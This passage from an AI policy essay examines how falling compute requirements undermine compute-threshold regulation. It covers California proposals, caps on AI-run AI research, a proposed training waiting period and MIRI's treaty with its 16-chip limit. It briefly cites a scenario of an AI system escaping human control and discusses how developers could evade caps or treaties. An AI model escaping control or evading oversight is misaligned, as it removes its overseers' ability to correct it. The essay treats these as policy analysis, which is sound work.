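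In 2025, California's expert group recommended combining several measures. According to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, the group's *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* favoured thresholds that consider a model's capabilities and number of commercial users, and that governments can update. A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists valuation, money raised, research spending, revenue and number of AI staff alongside a 10^26 compute threshold that a commission could adjust. Using more measures makes a rule harder to evade through efficiency alone, but only the capability measure would detect a group of ten people with a new algorithm. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) still treats which companies to cover as an open question in implementing SB 53.

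A capability trigger depends on what a model can do, however it was trained. It suits falling compute needs best, because it covers an efficient model that can help someone make a biological weapon on the same terms as an inefficient one. But it is hard to determine what each model can do. Requiring every developer to test every model would burden small companies much more than any compute threshold would, and requiring only large developers to test would make the rule depend on developer size as well. Compute is still useful as an easy way to decide who must run the tests.

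Some recent proposals would give governments much stronger powers, triggered by a model's capabilities or the harm it could cause. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. This standard is demanding, and by the time officials could prove an imminent risk, someone might already have copied the model. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI outright. A ban on a capability that no one has yet built does not rely on a compute threshold that better algorithms could make outdated,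 but officials would have to recognise the capability before a developer reached it.

### Limits on AI systems doing AI research

The November proposals in California would use compute in a new way. Wiblin reports that companies would have to tell the state every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research, and that the state could cap that share. The feedback loop described earlier would do harm by making compute needs fall faster, and a cap could slow that fall.

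The proposal has two weaknesses. Because it limits a share rather than an amount, a company that quadrupled its chips could quadruple its AI-run research without exceeding the cap. Wiblin points out that the law would also have to define AI research so that companies couldn't avoid the cap by calling the work something else. He adds that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, welcomed most parts of the report by name but not this proposal.

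Amodei's plan from the same month would slow the loop with a waiting period instead of a compute-based rule. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he asked Congress to bar developers, for 60 to 90 days, from using a new frontier model to train its successors, so that researchers could test it first. A waiting period needs no estimate of algorithmic progress and can't go out of date as a FLOP threshold does. It would give evaluators notice about models from companies that obey it, but it wouldn't affect an outsider whose method needs less compute. It would slow a large company only if the company's newest model was contributing substantially to its research.

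### Preparing for models nobody caught

A second part of Anthropic's June framework asks governments to invest in defences such as disease surveillance, stockpiles and hardened infrastructure. These would make biological and cyber attacks harder and limit the damage, without anyone having to find the developer of the model used. Pilz and colleagues made a similar argument when they recommended screening orders for synthetic DNA.

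Unlike most of the other remedies, these measures would keep some of their value after a sudden break. But Anthropic says they take years to build and can't be set up in a crisis, so they have to be funded before anyone knows whether the break will happen. They also protect much better against people misusing AI than against an AI system escaping human control, and the scenario Byrnes describes is mainly the latter.

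### Restricting algorithms themselves

MIRI's treaty proposal goes furthest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a regime like the one Barnett examined, run by a coalition that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24, and require members to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into monitored facilities.

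Those numbers leave a small margin. Sixteen H100s running for a year at 40 per cent of peak speed perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of the banned amount. If a dangerous model needs slightly more than 10^24 FLOP when the treaty begins, and compute needs keep falling threefold a year, a hidden cluster of 16 chips could train it in a one-year run after about a year and a half. If compute needs fall sixfold a year, such a run would be possible after less than a year. By then, as Barnett warned, lowering the cap would no longer help.

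Scher and colleagues therefore also propose banning research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify, including work on more efficient training. About half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue would have fit under a cap as low as GPT-2's training compute, so a limit on chips alone would still allow much of this research. Scher and colleagues concede that new methods could still weaken the treaty, and that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

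Forethought's analysis suggests that the gains available in small runs have grown only about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, the 16-chip cluster would need about three and a half years instead of one and a half, and a hard cap without a research ban would last longer than MIRI fears. But the estimate comes from far smaller runs than 16 chips can do in a year, and it leaves out better data and reasoning training. The case for a research ban is therefore stronger for people who expect rapid progress at small scale or a sudden jump than for people who trust the retraining experiments.

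The main objection to the treaty is that it would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count the chips in a building, but they can't observe ideas, and researchers can test many of them on computers that nobody would think of monitoring. Enforcement would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and legal penalties. The treaty would also stop useful work, because the same efficiency gains make medical and scientific models cheaper. In the United States, a ban on publishing would face a constitutional challenge. Wiblin already expects free-speech lawsuits against California's much milder proposals.

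The closest precedent is nuclear weapons. Since 1946, US law has treated information about their design as secret, even if a private citizen works it out. In 1979 the government persuaded a court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case a few months later after similar material appeared elsewhere. The leak did limited harm because anyone who wanted a bomb still needed uranium or plutonium. In compute-based oversight, the scarce material is chips. If someone published a method that needed only a few of them, regulators would have no scarce material left to control.

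Companies and governments can also slow the spread of methods by keeping them secret, without banning research. Amodei has urged Congress to tighten controls on chips and chip-making equipment, improve security for model weights and "algorithmic secrets", and act against distillation. Secrecy would make rivals take longer to catch up, but it can't stop independent discovery. It would also hide from regulators how efficient the best methods have become.

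Weak enforcement may matter more than better algorithms for export controls in the next few years. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of its H200 chips to China. If each chip were as fast as an H100, together they could perform about 10^28 FLOP in a year, a thousand times the EU threshold. Approving sales on that scale reduces a government's control far more than a year of algorithmic progress would.
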